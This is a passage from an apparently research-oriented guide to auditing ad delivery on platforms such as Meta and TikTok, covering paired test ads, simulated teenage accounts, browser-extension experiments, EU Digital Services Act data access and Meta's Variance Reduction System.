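The platform can also change the ad creatives. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026) describes a feature, available through the interface since June 28, that turns a still picture into a short animated video. If it animated the bookkeeping ad and the electrician ad differently, the ads would no longer differ only in the name of the course. Researchers can opt out for each creative and should save proof that they did.

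Losing control of placement could be more damaging. The settings that gave Burtch and colleagues balanced audiences in their fundraising experiment included showing the ads only in the Facebook news feed. In August 2026, Hutchinson reported in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* that Meta had told some advertisers, without giving a date, that it would remove this kind of choice. PPC Land noted that Meta's help pages still described manual placement as available. The suggested substitute lets advertisers cut their bid for a placement by up to 90%, which makes ads appear there less often but can't exclude them.

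Changes to reports can also disrupt an audit. On June 22, Meta replaced the media markets in its regional reports with another company's. The 2019 and 2024 audits used the old markets to infer race. The method should still work, since it only needs separate regions, and Imana and colleagues also tried it with states. But researchers will have to redraw their lists, and new results may not match old ones exactly. Since August 6, some accounts have also had to request certain breakdowns, including how often people saw an ad and results by hour in the viewer's time zone.

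Other companies have made similar changes. Google announces a new way to optimise campaigns with limited budgets in *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*. Microsoft removes a cap on bids in *AI Max for Search and other product news for August 2026* (2026), and PPC Land's *ChatGPT ad budgets lose fixed daily caps* (2026) covers ads in OpenAI's chatbot.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | What a researcher can do |
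|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Daily budgets become seven-day averages, even for running campaigns | Compare actual spending, and run both ads for a full week |
| From August 17 | Google | Campaigns with limited budgets move toward the advertiser's target cost | Avoid target-based bidding, or report results before and after separately |
| September | Google | Search campaigns lose manual language targeting | Use the same language in both ads and on both linked pages |
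| October 1 | Microsoft | Many new campaigns lose the maximum price per click | Use a portfolio bid strategy, which keeps it |

When a platform introduces a change gradually, it can spoil a comparison between test campaigns, as Google's bidding change shows. *Bid controls shrink as ad measurement breaks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a campaign with a $10 target that had been getting results for $5 each. Under the new rule, its cost per result drifts toward $10, so the same budget buys fewer results. If the change reached one test campaign before the other, their audiences could differ for that reason alone. In September, Google also began moving older Search features to AI Max, its set of automated tools, according to *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns* (Adegbola, 2026).

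Sometimes a platform changes only the default setting. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* explains that automatic bidding is preselected for eligible new ad groups, but advertisers can still set a maximum bid manually.

The companies argue that automation gets advertisers better results. Microsoft, for instance, writes that price caps often conflict with an advertiser's other targets. Automated settings also have one advantage for an audit, because many real advertisers use them. A researcher who leaves both course ads on the defaults can still find out whether the two ads reach different people, but loses much of the ability to tell why.

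### Could the platform recognise the test?

If researchers published their plan for the course ads before the experiment, Meta would know the pictures, regions and settings in advance. It could then block the ads or deliver them more evenly than usual. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had done something similar, using software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

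A company that recognized an auditor's test ads and wanted to look fair would try to hide skew, so recognition is unlikely to explain a large skew. Finding no skew is more ambiguous, because either the system is even-handed or it treated the test ads specially. Recognition therefore matters most in tests of whether a platform has fixed a problem.

An embargoed registration is a sensible response, because it keeps the time-stamped plan private until the researcher publishes the results. Matias and colleagues add that platforms may be able to read messages between researchers and testers, so a team testing Meta shouldn't discuss the test on Messenger. They suggest end-to-end encryption, which prevents the service carrying a message from reading it.

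An embargo doesn't hide other signs of an audit. The ad account may be in a known auditor's name or paid for with a university card. Pairs of ads with identical budgets, aimed at lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters, would also stand out if anyone looked. Secrecy also has a scientific drawback, since outside experts can't point out flaws in a plan they haven't seen.

The protection also ends on publication, because Meta can use the archive that lets another team repeat the experiment to identify the ads. Rerunning the same pictures every few months makes them even easier to recognise. A new team can choose new vacancies or courses by a published rule, which keeps the method repeatable without reusing the ads.

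A researcher could also test for recognition directly. The college could run the same two course ads from its own long-standing account while the researcher runs them from the university's, each to a separate random half of the audience. The accounts' different histories might change who sees the ads but should affect both ads in a pair in much the same way, so the researcher would compare the gap between the ads in one account with the gap in the other. If the gap repeatedly appeared in the college's account but not in the university's, special treatment would be a serious possibility.

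## What can user-side tests and granted data access add?

A dashboard reports only on the researcher's own ads, whichever account runs them, so it can't show what else Ana saw that day. Her feed may also have contained a loan offer, a friend's holiday photos and a video of a make-up artist who was paid to praise a lipstick. An auditor who wants to know what advertising reaches a 16-year-old, or whether women see more loan ads than men do, needs to see everything that appears on users' screens.

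A user-side test records what the platform shows to real or simulated users. Researchers can instead get the platform's own records if the company agrees to share them or the law requires it to.

### Accounts that pose as teenagers

A simulated account, often called a sock puppet, belongs to no real person. Software operates it, scrolling through the feed and recording every item.

This method suits testing a rule in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) that bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's compliance by pairing users instead of ads. Each pair consisted of a 16- or 17-year-old and a 20- or 21-year-old with the same gender, interest and country (Germany). The birth date entered at registration was the only direct sign of age.

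On the first day, the software searched for videos about each account's interest, such as skincare, and watched, liked and saved the relevant ones. Both accounts in a pair then browsed TikTok at the same time for an hour a day, over ten days in December 2025. Each account watched, liked and saved the videos that a language model judged, from their descriptions, to fit its interest, and skipped the rest.

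A second model used three frames from each video to sort the videos into four groups: formal ads, which TikTok is paid to show; promotions the creator had labelled; unlabelled promotions; and everything else. Two of the researchers checked 113 of these classifications by hand and agreed with about 90%.

The team ran four pairs of accounts but analysed only three. The politics accounts had drifted into AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which neither the model nor the researchers could classify reliably. Dropping them was sensible, though the team made that choice after seeing the data. The remaining six accounts, with interests in beauty, fitness and gaming, saw 7,095 videos:

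| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Videos seen | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal ads | 28 (1.2%) | 515 (11.0%) |
| Formal ads that matched the account's interest | 4 of 28 (14%) | 109 of 515 (21%) |
| Creators' promotions, labelled or not | 237 (9.9%) | 566 (12.0%) |
| Promotions that matched the account's interest | 217 of 237 (92%) | 450 of 566 (80%) |

TikTok evidently treats some young accounts differently. In the fitness pair, the adult account received 301 formal ads and the minor account received none. But in the beauty pair, the minor account received more formal ads than the adult account, 21 compared with 6.

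Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal ads comply with the ban on profiling minors. The evidence for this is thin, because the three minors saw only 28 such ads between them. The researchers measured profiling by comparing the share of an account's ads that matched its interest with the share on that topic among other accounts of the same age. For the young gaming account, 3 of 7 formal ads were about gaming, compared with 2 of 21 for the other two minors. That 33-point gap is just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046), though an exact test, which is safer for such small counts, gives about 0.08. The researchers reasonably decline to draw a conclusion from it. But a gap had to be about that large to count as significant, and the largest effect among the adults was 16 points, so the audit could easily have missed profiling of minors at the adult level.

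The evidence on creators' promotions is much stronger. For the young beauty account, 136 of 148 promotions were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 for the other two minors. The gaps for the three minors ranged from 84 to 93 percentage points. The videos came from only six accounts, but all six showed the same pattern.

The beauty account had liked every beauty video it could find, so TikTok sent it more of them, and many beauty videos promote something. An algorithm that couldn't distinguish promotions from ordinary videos might produce the same result, so this finding doesn't mean that TikTok targets promotions at minors as such. The legal objection still applies, because the young user receives personalised commercial content either way.

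### Why a paid video may not be an "advertisement"

Under the DSA, a message is an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform specifically to promote it. If a cosmetics brand pays TikTok to show a video about a lipstick, the ban on profiling minors applies. If the brand instead pays a creator to post the same video, the ban doesn't apply, because nobody has paid TikTok to promote it. TikTok may then recommend the video to a 16-year-old because she likes make-up. EU consumer law forbids hidden marketing, but as Solarova and colleagues note, it doesn't specifically require platforms to detect or prevent the personalised delivery of such videos to minors.

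They want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, extend the profiling ban to match, and make platforms find and label undisclosed promotions. Their data support the claim that the current definition misses most of the commercial content young accounts see. Enforcing a wider definition would be harder because a video doesn't reveal whether its creator took money, and the audit's own model was wrong about one time in ten.

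### What a simulated account misses

The sock puppets had no friends, shopping history or earlier activity on TikTok, so an advertiser that targets people on an uploaded customer list or past visitors to its website would never reach them. Each had one interest and liked nearly everything that fitted it, which probably made their feeds more uniform than a real teenager's. They also used a desktop browser rather than the phone app.

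The researcher controls each account's age and behaviour, but the two accounts in a pair are most alike at the start. Once TikTok sends them different videos, they like different things, and their histories diverge. Two identical accounts registered as 16-year-olds might also receive rather different feeds by chance. Running identical pairs would measure this variation, and is probably the easiest way to improve the design.

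### Changing what real users see

Real users have the histories that sock puppets lack. With their consent, researchers can study their feeds through a browser extension, a program that reads web pages as they load. The NYU Ad Observatory used one to copy ads. An extension can also change the page before the user sees it, so researchers can run randomised experiments without the platform's help.

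Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, used this method in a pre-registered experiment on Facebook. The question was whether ads act like a price, so that people spend less time on the site when it shows them more ads. Facebook ads recruited US adults who mainly used desktop computers and offered them $21 to install the extension and complete two surveys. It only recorded their activity for six weeks, and then chance put each of the 1,825 users into one of four groups:

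| Group | Users | What the extension did |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 417 | Removed nearly all ads |
| Pure Control | 420 | Left the ads alone |
| Replace | 540 | Swapped ads for random ones that Facebook had chosen for other users |
| Keep Control | 448 | Replaced each ad with itself |

The Keep Control condition replaced each ad with itself because swapping ads can slow a page down or cause small glitches. Its users went through the same process as those in the Replace condition, so a difference between the two should come from the ads. The extension also held back each batch of posts until it had finished, and it never changed an ad that was already on the screen. Users therefore shouldn't have noticed anything disappear.

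Before the treatment, ads made up about 13% of the posts, comments and ads people saw on Facebook. In the Hide group that share fell to under 2%. The extension had no effect on phones, where participants did about half of their Facebook browsing, so the share fell by about 44% across all devices.

People who saw fewer ads looked at 9% more posts and comments, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Their time on Facebook rose by about half a minute a day, or 5%, which was not significant. Dividing that 5% by the estimated 82% fall in ads gives an elasticity of −0.064, meaning that 10% more ads would cut time on the site by about 0.6%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev cites a nine-year experiment on Facebook that found a similarly small elasticity, so a large effect seems unlikely.

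Members of the Replace group clicked on fewer ads, as one would expect when the ads suit somebody else. Over 19 weeks they also spent 13% less time on Facebook, which suggests that people value well-matched ads more than having no ads. But the registered plan covered only six weeks of treatment, and the effect on overall use of Facebook was not significant in that period. The 13% drop is therefore an exploratory finding that needs to be replicated.

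Dropouts can ruin this kind of study if more people leave one group than another. Here more than 70% of each group stayed for the first 12 weeks, with no detectable difference between groups. The sample is a bigger concern, because people who install a stranger's software for $21 may not resemble other Facebook users, and the experiment excluded phone-only users.

The extension also recorded the ads Facebook had meant to show before the extension intervened, information that no advertiser can see. Facebook kept sending the Hide group about as many ads as before, but it adjusted slightly for the Replace group, whose new ads became a little less typical for people like them. With this record, an experimenter can check whether the platform reacted to the treatment.

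In an audit of delivery, the researcher can survey participants about their race, gender and income, then compare the ads that different groups receive from every advertiser, without inferring race from a map. But a small test ad is unlikely to reach any of the participants. If Facebook has 200 million US users and a $20 ad reaches 1,500 of them, there is only about a 1% chance that one of 1,825 volunteers will see it. To follow particular test ads, the researcher would have to target the volunteers directly, for instance with a custom audience they had agreed to.

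An extension also can't change what the platform sends. It can hide a loan ad, but can't make Meta's auction ignore gender.

### Building the experiment into the platform

Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, compare seven ways of experimenting on social media, from surveys and computer simulations to experiments that a platform runs on its own users. They rate each on nine properties, including realism, control, independence from the platform and ease of repetition. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements on a three-point scale, so they are only a rough guide to the trade-offs.

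They found no established design that was highly realistic and also did at least moderately well on control, independence, legal and ethical compliance, and reproducibility. A survey with mock posts is easy to control and repeat, but it records only what people say they would do. An experiment through ordinary accounts or ads observes natural behaviour, but the platform decides who sees what.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that researchers can get around the limits of closed platforms by using open ones. On Bluesky, a social network built on a public protocol, outsiders can supply the app, the ranking of posts or the moderation. A researcher could offer a custom feed, randomly assign consenting subscribers to two ranking rules, and publish the code for both. This would be very useful for learning how ranking affects readers, but it wouldn't show how Meta ranks ads, because the researcher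 would be testing their own system.

### Independence by permission

A company can change its own system for any number of users on every device. In 2020 Meta let outside academics design experiments on its users around the US presidential election. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta's staff implemented the treatments and handled the raw data.

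In one experiment with about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some saw the newest posts first for three months while the rest kept the usual ranking. People with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe other experiments in the project on reshared posts and like-minded sources.

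The project also tested advertising by removing political ads from some people's feeds for six weeks before the election. The experiment involved about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. A browser extension could hardly match this experiment, since it would miss phone use and tens of thousands of people would need to install it.

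The dispute is over how independent the work was. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model, because Meta could shape what the academics knew to ask.

In 2024, researchers led by Chhandak Bagchi at the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce untrustworthy news. The random comparison was still fair, but the "usual" feed included this temporary change, which pre-registration did not guard against, so the results may not describe Facebook in an ordinary month.

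Meta also chooses which teams to invite. It can't run such a project for every team with a good question, and it has little reason to pick the questions that might embarrass it most.

### What European law gives researchers

In the EU, the DSA requires some data access by law. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, a tenth of its population. In *Digital Services Act*, a summary of the law, Peers (2026) lists services from Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X among those covered and notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

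Article 39 requires these companies to publish a searchable archive of their ads. For each ad, the archive must include the content, the advertiser, who paid, the dates, the main targeting choices and the number of people reached. Researchers can use this to find out which employers exclude older people, for example. The archive is much less useful for studying delivery, because the law doesn't require a breakdown by gender or race of the people who saw each ad.

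TikTok's archive also lists creators' promotions, but only if the creator labelled them. In the audit by Solarova and colleagues, 94% of the promotions that young accounts saw had no label, so somebody searching the archive wouldn't find them.

Some companies have tried to delay publishing information about their advertisers. According to Peers, Amazon won a temporary court order, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned it. The courts also refused similar requests from Pornhub and XVideos.

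Article 40 covers data for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content, harm to minors or discrimination. Under Article 40(12), a qualifying researcher applies directly to the platform for data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts. Solarova and colleagues argue that this provision also permits research bots that break TikTok's terms, if the bots are used to study a systemic risk. That reading goes beyond a right to public data, since the team also created fictitious users.

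Article 40(4) goes further because it covers data the public can't see. An auditor could in principle ask Meta for its predicted action rates for the bookkeeping and electrician ads, broken down by the viewer's gender. Paired ads can only partly establish whether a skew came from the predictions or from rival bids, but with those figures the auditor could find out.

Researchers need several approvals to get platform data. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also show that they can protect the data they request, that they need it, and that the project concerns systemic risk in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán handles most of the big platforms because their European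 headquarters are in Ireland.

The Commission's 2025 delegated act, a set of detailed rules, created a single online portal for applications. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but the regulator in the platform's home country makes the final decision. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can then ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets, or go to mediation. It may also be able to appeal to the courts.

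### The first year of applications

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data, submitted on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The team applied through the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator refused the application on February 19, 2026, after around 80 working days. The application had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the team hadn't proved its status as vetted researchers, explained its independence from commercial interests in enough detail, or shown that it could keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in an earlier trial of the access procedure, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the refusal.

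The Commission and national regulators met the platforms on May 19 to prepare for the first data access requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September, regulators had not approved any application for non-public data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, which Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Regulators were sending applications back through several rounds of questions, and researchers comparing platforms had to apply separately for each one.

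Some caution is reasonable after Cambridge Analytica, because the data may include people's private behaviour. But a study of an election or a new ad system loses much of its value if the data arrive two years late.

Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data". Annabell argues that platforms tend to interpret the word as ready-made, anonymous totals, which suits them. This matters to an ad auditor because the dashboard already shows totals for two ads but not the predictions behind them.

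### The fine on X

The EU first enforced these duties against X, which the Commission fined €120 million on December 5, 2025. *The DSA Two Years On*, a review by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, lists the grounds as the deceptive design of X's blue checkmarks, an ad archive that wasn't transparent enough, and a failure to give researchers access to public data.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to put this right. According to EUbusiness's *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised a faster ad archive with better search tools, more information about each ad and access for researchers' software. It also promised to process applications for public data faster, provide the data free, and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months to make these changes, until about mid-January 2027, and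 must then submit an independent audit of them.

The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had advised in June that the plan's proposed changes were partly adequate and its audit arrangements insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X had to take into account. An outside researcher could run a few ads on X and check whether they appear in the archive, without waiting for the audit.

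X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On September 24, 2026, the US government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects mainly to whom the Commission held responsible. It argues that the EU extended its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction, and that the Commission ignored the legal separation between a company and its shareholders by including Musk personally and his unrelated businesses.

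The Commission replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, and that it enforces them objectively and has plenty of evidence (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). US officials have also described the DSA as censorship. That complaint has little to do with the ad archive rule, which requires X to publish information about ads but doesn't require it to remove any.

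The US objection to the treatment of Musk raises a real legal question, but researchers would not necessarily lose their access if the court accepted it. A judgment about who must pay the fine could leave X's duties under Articles 39 and 40 intact. A broader ruling on jurisdiction would matter much more, since most of the platforms that ad auditors study are American.

### Choosing a design

Each design gives the researcher a different combination of visibility and control:

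| Design | What it observes | What the researcher assigns | Who can verify the data | Who can stop the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test ads | Totals for the researcher's own ads | The ads and targeting, but not the viewers | Mainly the platform | The platform, by rejecting ads or closing the account |
| Simulated accounts | Everything on the account's screen | The account's stated age, location and behaviour | Anyone with the recordings | The platform, by blocking the accounts |
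| Browser extension | What consenting users see on a computer | Changes to the page, but not what the platform sends | The researcher, from the recorded pages | The platform, by blocking the extension or changing its pages |
| Custom feed on an open platform | How subscribers use the feed | Which version each subscriber gets | Other researchers, if the code and data are public | The operators of the services it relies on |
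| Company partnership | Internal records and surveys | Treatments that the company agrees to carry out | The company, and outsiders only in part | The company |
| Public ad archive (Article 39) | Ads, advertisers, targeting and reach | Nothing | Anyone, for ads they already know about | The platform, by running the archive badly, at the risk of a fine |
| Public data (Article 40(12)) | Posts and public counts | Nothing | Anyone who can see the same posts | The platform, by refusing access, at the risk of a fine |
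| Non-public data (Article 40(4)) | The internal records that a regulator approves | Nothing | Mainly the platform | The regulator, by refusing or withdrawing access |

Simulated accounts and browser extensions provide the best independent record of what appeared on a screen, but company records are far better for explaining why. The legal routes to those records don't let researchers assign treatments, so an auditor who received Meta's predictions for every job ad might still want to run a matched pair of ads to find out what changing the picture does.

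### Do a company's records still need checking?

Even a well-meaning company can give researchers bad data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given to misinformation researchers left out about half of its US users, mostly people whose political leanings it couldn't determine. The Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto noticed the problem by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published. Some academics had already spent many months analysing the faulty data.

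Test ads are a convenient check on an archive because the researcher knows exactly what it should contain for them. If the college's researcher runs 24 ads in Germany, all 24 should appear in Meta's archive with the right text, dates and payer. If one is missing, the archive is incomplete. But if all 24 are there, the researcher can rule out only failure rates above about 12%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 ads.

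The number of people reached is harder to check because the dashboard figure also comes from Meta, so the researcher needs a count from the users' side. Volunteers could use a browser extension to record each ad as it appears, and a vetted researcher could ask Meta for its records of the same people, with their consent. If Meta's files randomly omitted 1% of showings, comparing 300 recorded showings with the files would reveal at least one omission 95% of the time.

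Omissions are not always random, though. In the 2021 dataset, a panel of only committed Democrats and Republicans might have found nothing missing. The volunteers therefore have to include the kinds of people most likely to be missing from the company's records.

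## Can outside experiments check whether a platform has kept its commitments?

An outsider can check a commitment only if breaking it would have a visible effect. In 2019 Facebook agreed to remove several targeting options for housing, job and credit ads, and anyone with an ad account can see whether those options are gone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022), filed against Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleges that in April 2021 advertisers could still use prohibited options to target credit ads.

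Facebook also promised that the housing, job and credit version of its tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's customers would not consider gender. Outside researchers gave both the original tool and this version customer lists made up only of men. The original produced an audience that was 99% male, and the new version produced one that was over 95% male. The U.S. Department of Justice cited this result against Meta. But the new version may have ignored the gender field, as promised, and still found mostly men, because people's interests and online habits reveal a lot about their gender. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether Facebook had kept its promise, only that the promise hadn't prevented heavily skewed audiences.

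The government and Meta settled the lawsuit in June 2022. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta dropped the similar-customers tool for housing ads. This time it also committed to a result, agreeing to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who see it. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to do this, and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

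### How the settlement measures balance

For each group of users, VRS compares the delivery ratio with the eligible ratio. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the ad's impressions. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the ad's eligible audience received in the past 30 days. That audience is everyone who fits the targeting and saw at least one ad on Meta in that time.

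Users who see more ads therefore count for more in the eligible ratio. Suppose an apartment ad's eligible audience contains 500 women who each saw 300 ads last month and 500 men who each saw 200. Women are half of the audience, but they received 150,000 of the 250,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 60%.

Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios:

**Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

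Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but the ad delivers 40% of its impressions to men and 60% to women:

**½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1**

Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would balance the ad.

The formula counts impressions, so an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The same formula applied to reach would give 0.49, almost the worst possible score.

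A small group can also lose most of its share without changing the variance much. For race, the formula covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Suppose their eligible ratios are 15%, 15%, 60% and 10%, and their shares of the ad's impressions are 5%, 15%, 70% and 10%. African American users have lost two-thirds of their share, but the variance is only 10%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds.

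VRS measures gender and race separately, so it can also miss disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose an ad's audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If the ad went only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, it would have zero variance on both measures even though no Black women saw it.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, proposes stricter minimum standards. They would measure reach, cover every protected characteristic, and set goals that don't depend on the platform's past ad delivery. They would also apply to ads for insurance, education and health care. The explainer comes from the advocacy group Upturn and draws on the 2025 study by Imana and colleagues, two of whom gave feedback on it, so it is not independent evidence about VRS.

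### Most ads must pass, but not every ad

The settlement doesn't limit the variance of any single ad. It sets targets for coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within 10% or 5%. In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta agreed to raise these targets in three stages during 2023. The table compares the final targets with the results that Guidehouse, the official reviewer, confirmed for May to August 2024:

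| Variance within | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta beat every target. Even so, about one in seven of the larger ads had a race variance above 10%.

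The targets also give an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues used about 32,900 US political ads to estimate how much this could matter. The 81% target allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% threshold for race. If those were the 19% with the most impressions, they would account for 79% of all impressions.

This shows only what the targets would allow Meta to do. According to a U.S. Department of Justice press release from January 2023, VRS will operate on all housing ads. Meta's data list the impressions for each ad, so the reviewer could easily calculate the share of impressions that came from ads within the threshold. That share would show whether the largest ads were the ones that missed it.

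### How VRS changes who wins

VRS works by changing an ad's bid. In a made-up example, an apartment ad bids $1.00 a click and has a quality score worth $0.005. The model predicts a 4% chance that Ana will click and a 2% chance that Ben will, so the ad's total value is $0.045 for Ana and $0.025 for Ben. If the best rival ad is worth $0.030 for each of them, only Ana sees the apartment ad.

If the ad has reached too few people like Ben, VRS can multiply the bid for him by 1.5. This raises the total value to $0.035, so the ad wins. VRS can also halve the bid for Ana, which lowers her total to $0.025, so the ad loses. Both changes move the audience toward balance, but only the first shows the apartment ad to someone who would not otherwise have seen it.

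A machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid based on the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. Its inputs don't include the user's race or gender. The advertiser learns nothing about these adjustments.

If VRS mostly lowers bids, it can reduce the variance without showing the ad to anyone who would otherwise have missed it. This is called levelling down, and the settlement doesn't rule it out, because it sets no minimum for how many people an ad reaches.

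### What the official reviewer can confirm

Meta's settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice has Meta pay the reviewer, but includes some safeguards. The reviewer can't have worked for either side on this matter, and must disclose any other work for them in the past five years. If Meta misses its targets once, it has to explain why and describe a remedy. If it misses them twice in a row, the parties can begin a dispute process that may end in court.

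The reviewer has a right to the information it needs to verify the coverage figures, but the settlement doesn't require it to find out whether VRS makes ads more expensive or helps more people see them.

Guidehouse went a little beyond checking the arithmetic by using artificial data to test how Meta samples users and estimates race. It found no bias in the sampling, but coverage depended on how the software assigns race. Meta puts a user in a racial group if their surname and postal area make that group more than 50% likely, and a different cut-off would give different results. Guidehouse accepted the cut-off because it is standard practice.

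Meta also adds random noise to its race counts to protect privacy. Guidehouse found that this could sometimes improve the coverage figures, such as when many ads have few impressions, but judged that it hadn't affected the verdict. Imana and colleagues object that Meta never told the reviewer how strong the noise is. Guidehouse's report seems to contradict this, because it says Meta's agreement with the government defines the noise settings. Imana and colleagues' better point is that Meta can easily blame the noise for any mismatch between its figures and someone else's.

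According to the U.S. Department of Justice letter, the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. Meta's duty to balance housing ads and report on them lasted only for that term. To check whether the system still works, an outsider can repeat the 2025 experiment by Imana and colleagues for $40 a pair.

### The same ad with and without a housing label

Imana and colleagues used a housing label to switch VRS on for one of two otherwise identical ads, then compared the results. They tested six creatives on three audiences for race and three for gender, for a total of 36 pairs of ads. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

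In the race tests, variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the label, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. If each creative counts as one observation and VRS has no effect, the chance of all six improving is one in 64, even without accounting for the size of the improvements. The gender tests are less informative because most of the ads were already close to balance without VRS.

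Unlike the official review, the race tests used the race that people had given in their voter records. VRS balances race as Meta estimates it, and the result suggests that this also balances audiences by self-reported race, at least for Black and white voters in North Carolina.

However, the label reduced mean reach by 9.82%, so an ad that would have reached 1,000 people reached about 902. It also raised the cost per person reached by an average of 12.02%. These figures are consistent, because reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same money raises the average cost by about 11%, and an average of separate increases is usually slightly higher. Guidehouse couldn't have found the rise in cost, because Meta gave it no cost data.

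The hair-product ad was expected to skew toward Black women. Four of its six pairs showed levelling down, meaning that the labelled copy reached fewer people in both groups, either Black and white or women and men. The researchers report this breakdown only for this ad, so it may not be typical. They later corrected an error in their figures for men, but their conclusions didn't change.

The hair-product ad also provided a small test of Meta's voluntary commitment. The researchers ran it on three audiences with a job label and with a credit label:

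| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |

With a job or credit label, variance stayed above 10%. This suggests that balancing was much weaker where the settlement didn't require it. It doesn't show that Meta broke an agreement, because Meta had said that these ads used the same system but hadn't promised the same targets. One hair advertisement is also weak evidence for a claim about job ads. A better test would pair two real vacancies that attract different people, such as the pizza and grocery driving jobs from the 2021 audit, and give both the required job label. A large gap between their audiences would show that VRS was not balancing real job ads well.

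### Could something else explain the result?

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average of the labelled ads, 42% Black and 58% white, as their baseline. Using that average is partly circular.

The circularity can't explain the main finding. Ads for golf and for a hair product reached very different audiences without the label and similar ones with it, and choosing a different baseline wouldn't change that. But the experiment could have missed an error in the baseline. If the eligible audience had actually been 50% Black and VRS had steered every ad to 42%, the variance would still have looked small.

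Imana and colleagues partly ruled this out by uploading each racial group separately and asking Meta how many accounts it had matched. Meta's answers implied that the audience was 43% Black and 57% white, very close to the estimate. The check is only approximate because Meta reports these sizes as ranges and counts people rather than impressions.

The two copies of each ad also ran on separate audiences, so one may have faced tougher competition. But the audiences were random draws from the same voter file, and chance differences in competition are unlikely to have run in the same direction in all 18 race pairs. Uneven competition matters more for the cost finding, because a 12% difference is smaller and the paper gives no margin of error for it. To save money, the team did not repeat the race tests with the regions swapped, so some of the variance without VRS may reflect regional tastes.

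The experiment tested the housing label, which restricts an advertiser's targeting options as well as triggering VRS. Those restrictions probably didn't balance the audiences, because job and credit ads face similar ones and their audiences stayed unbalanced. The paper doesn't report whether the job and credit labels also raised costs, which would help show whether VRS itself raised the cost of housing ads.

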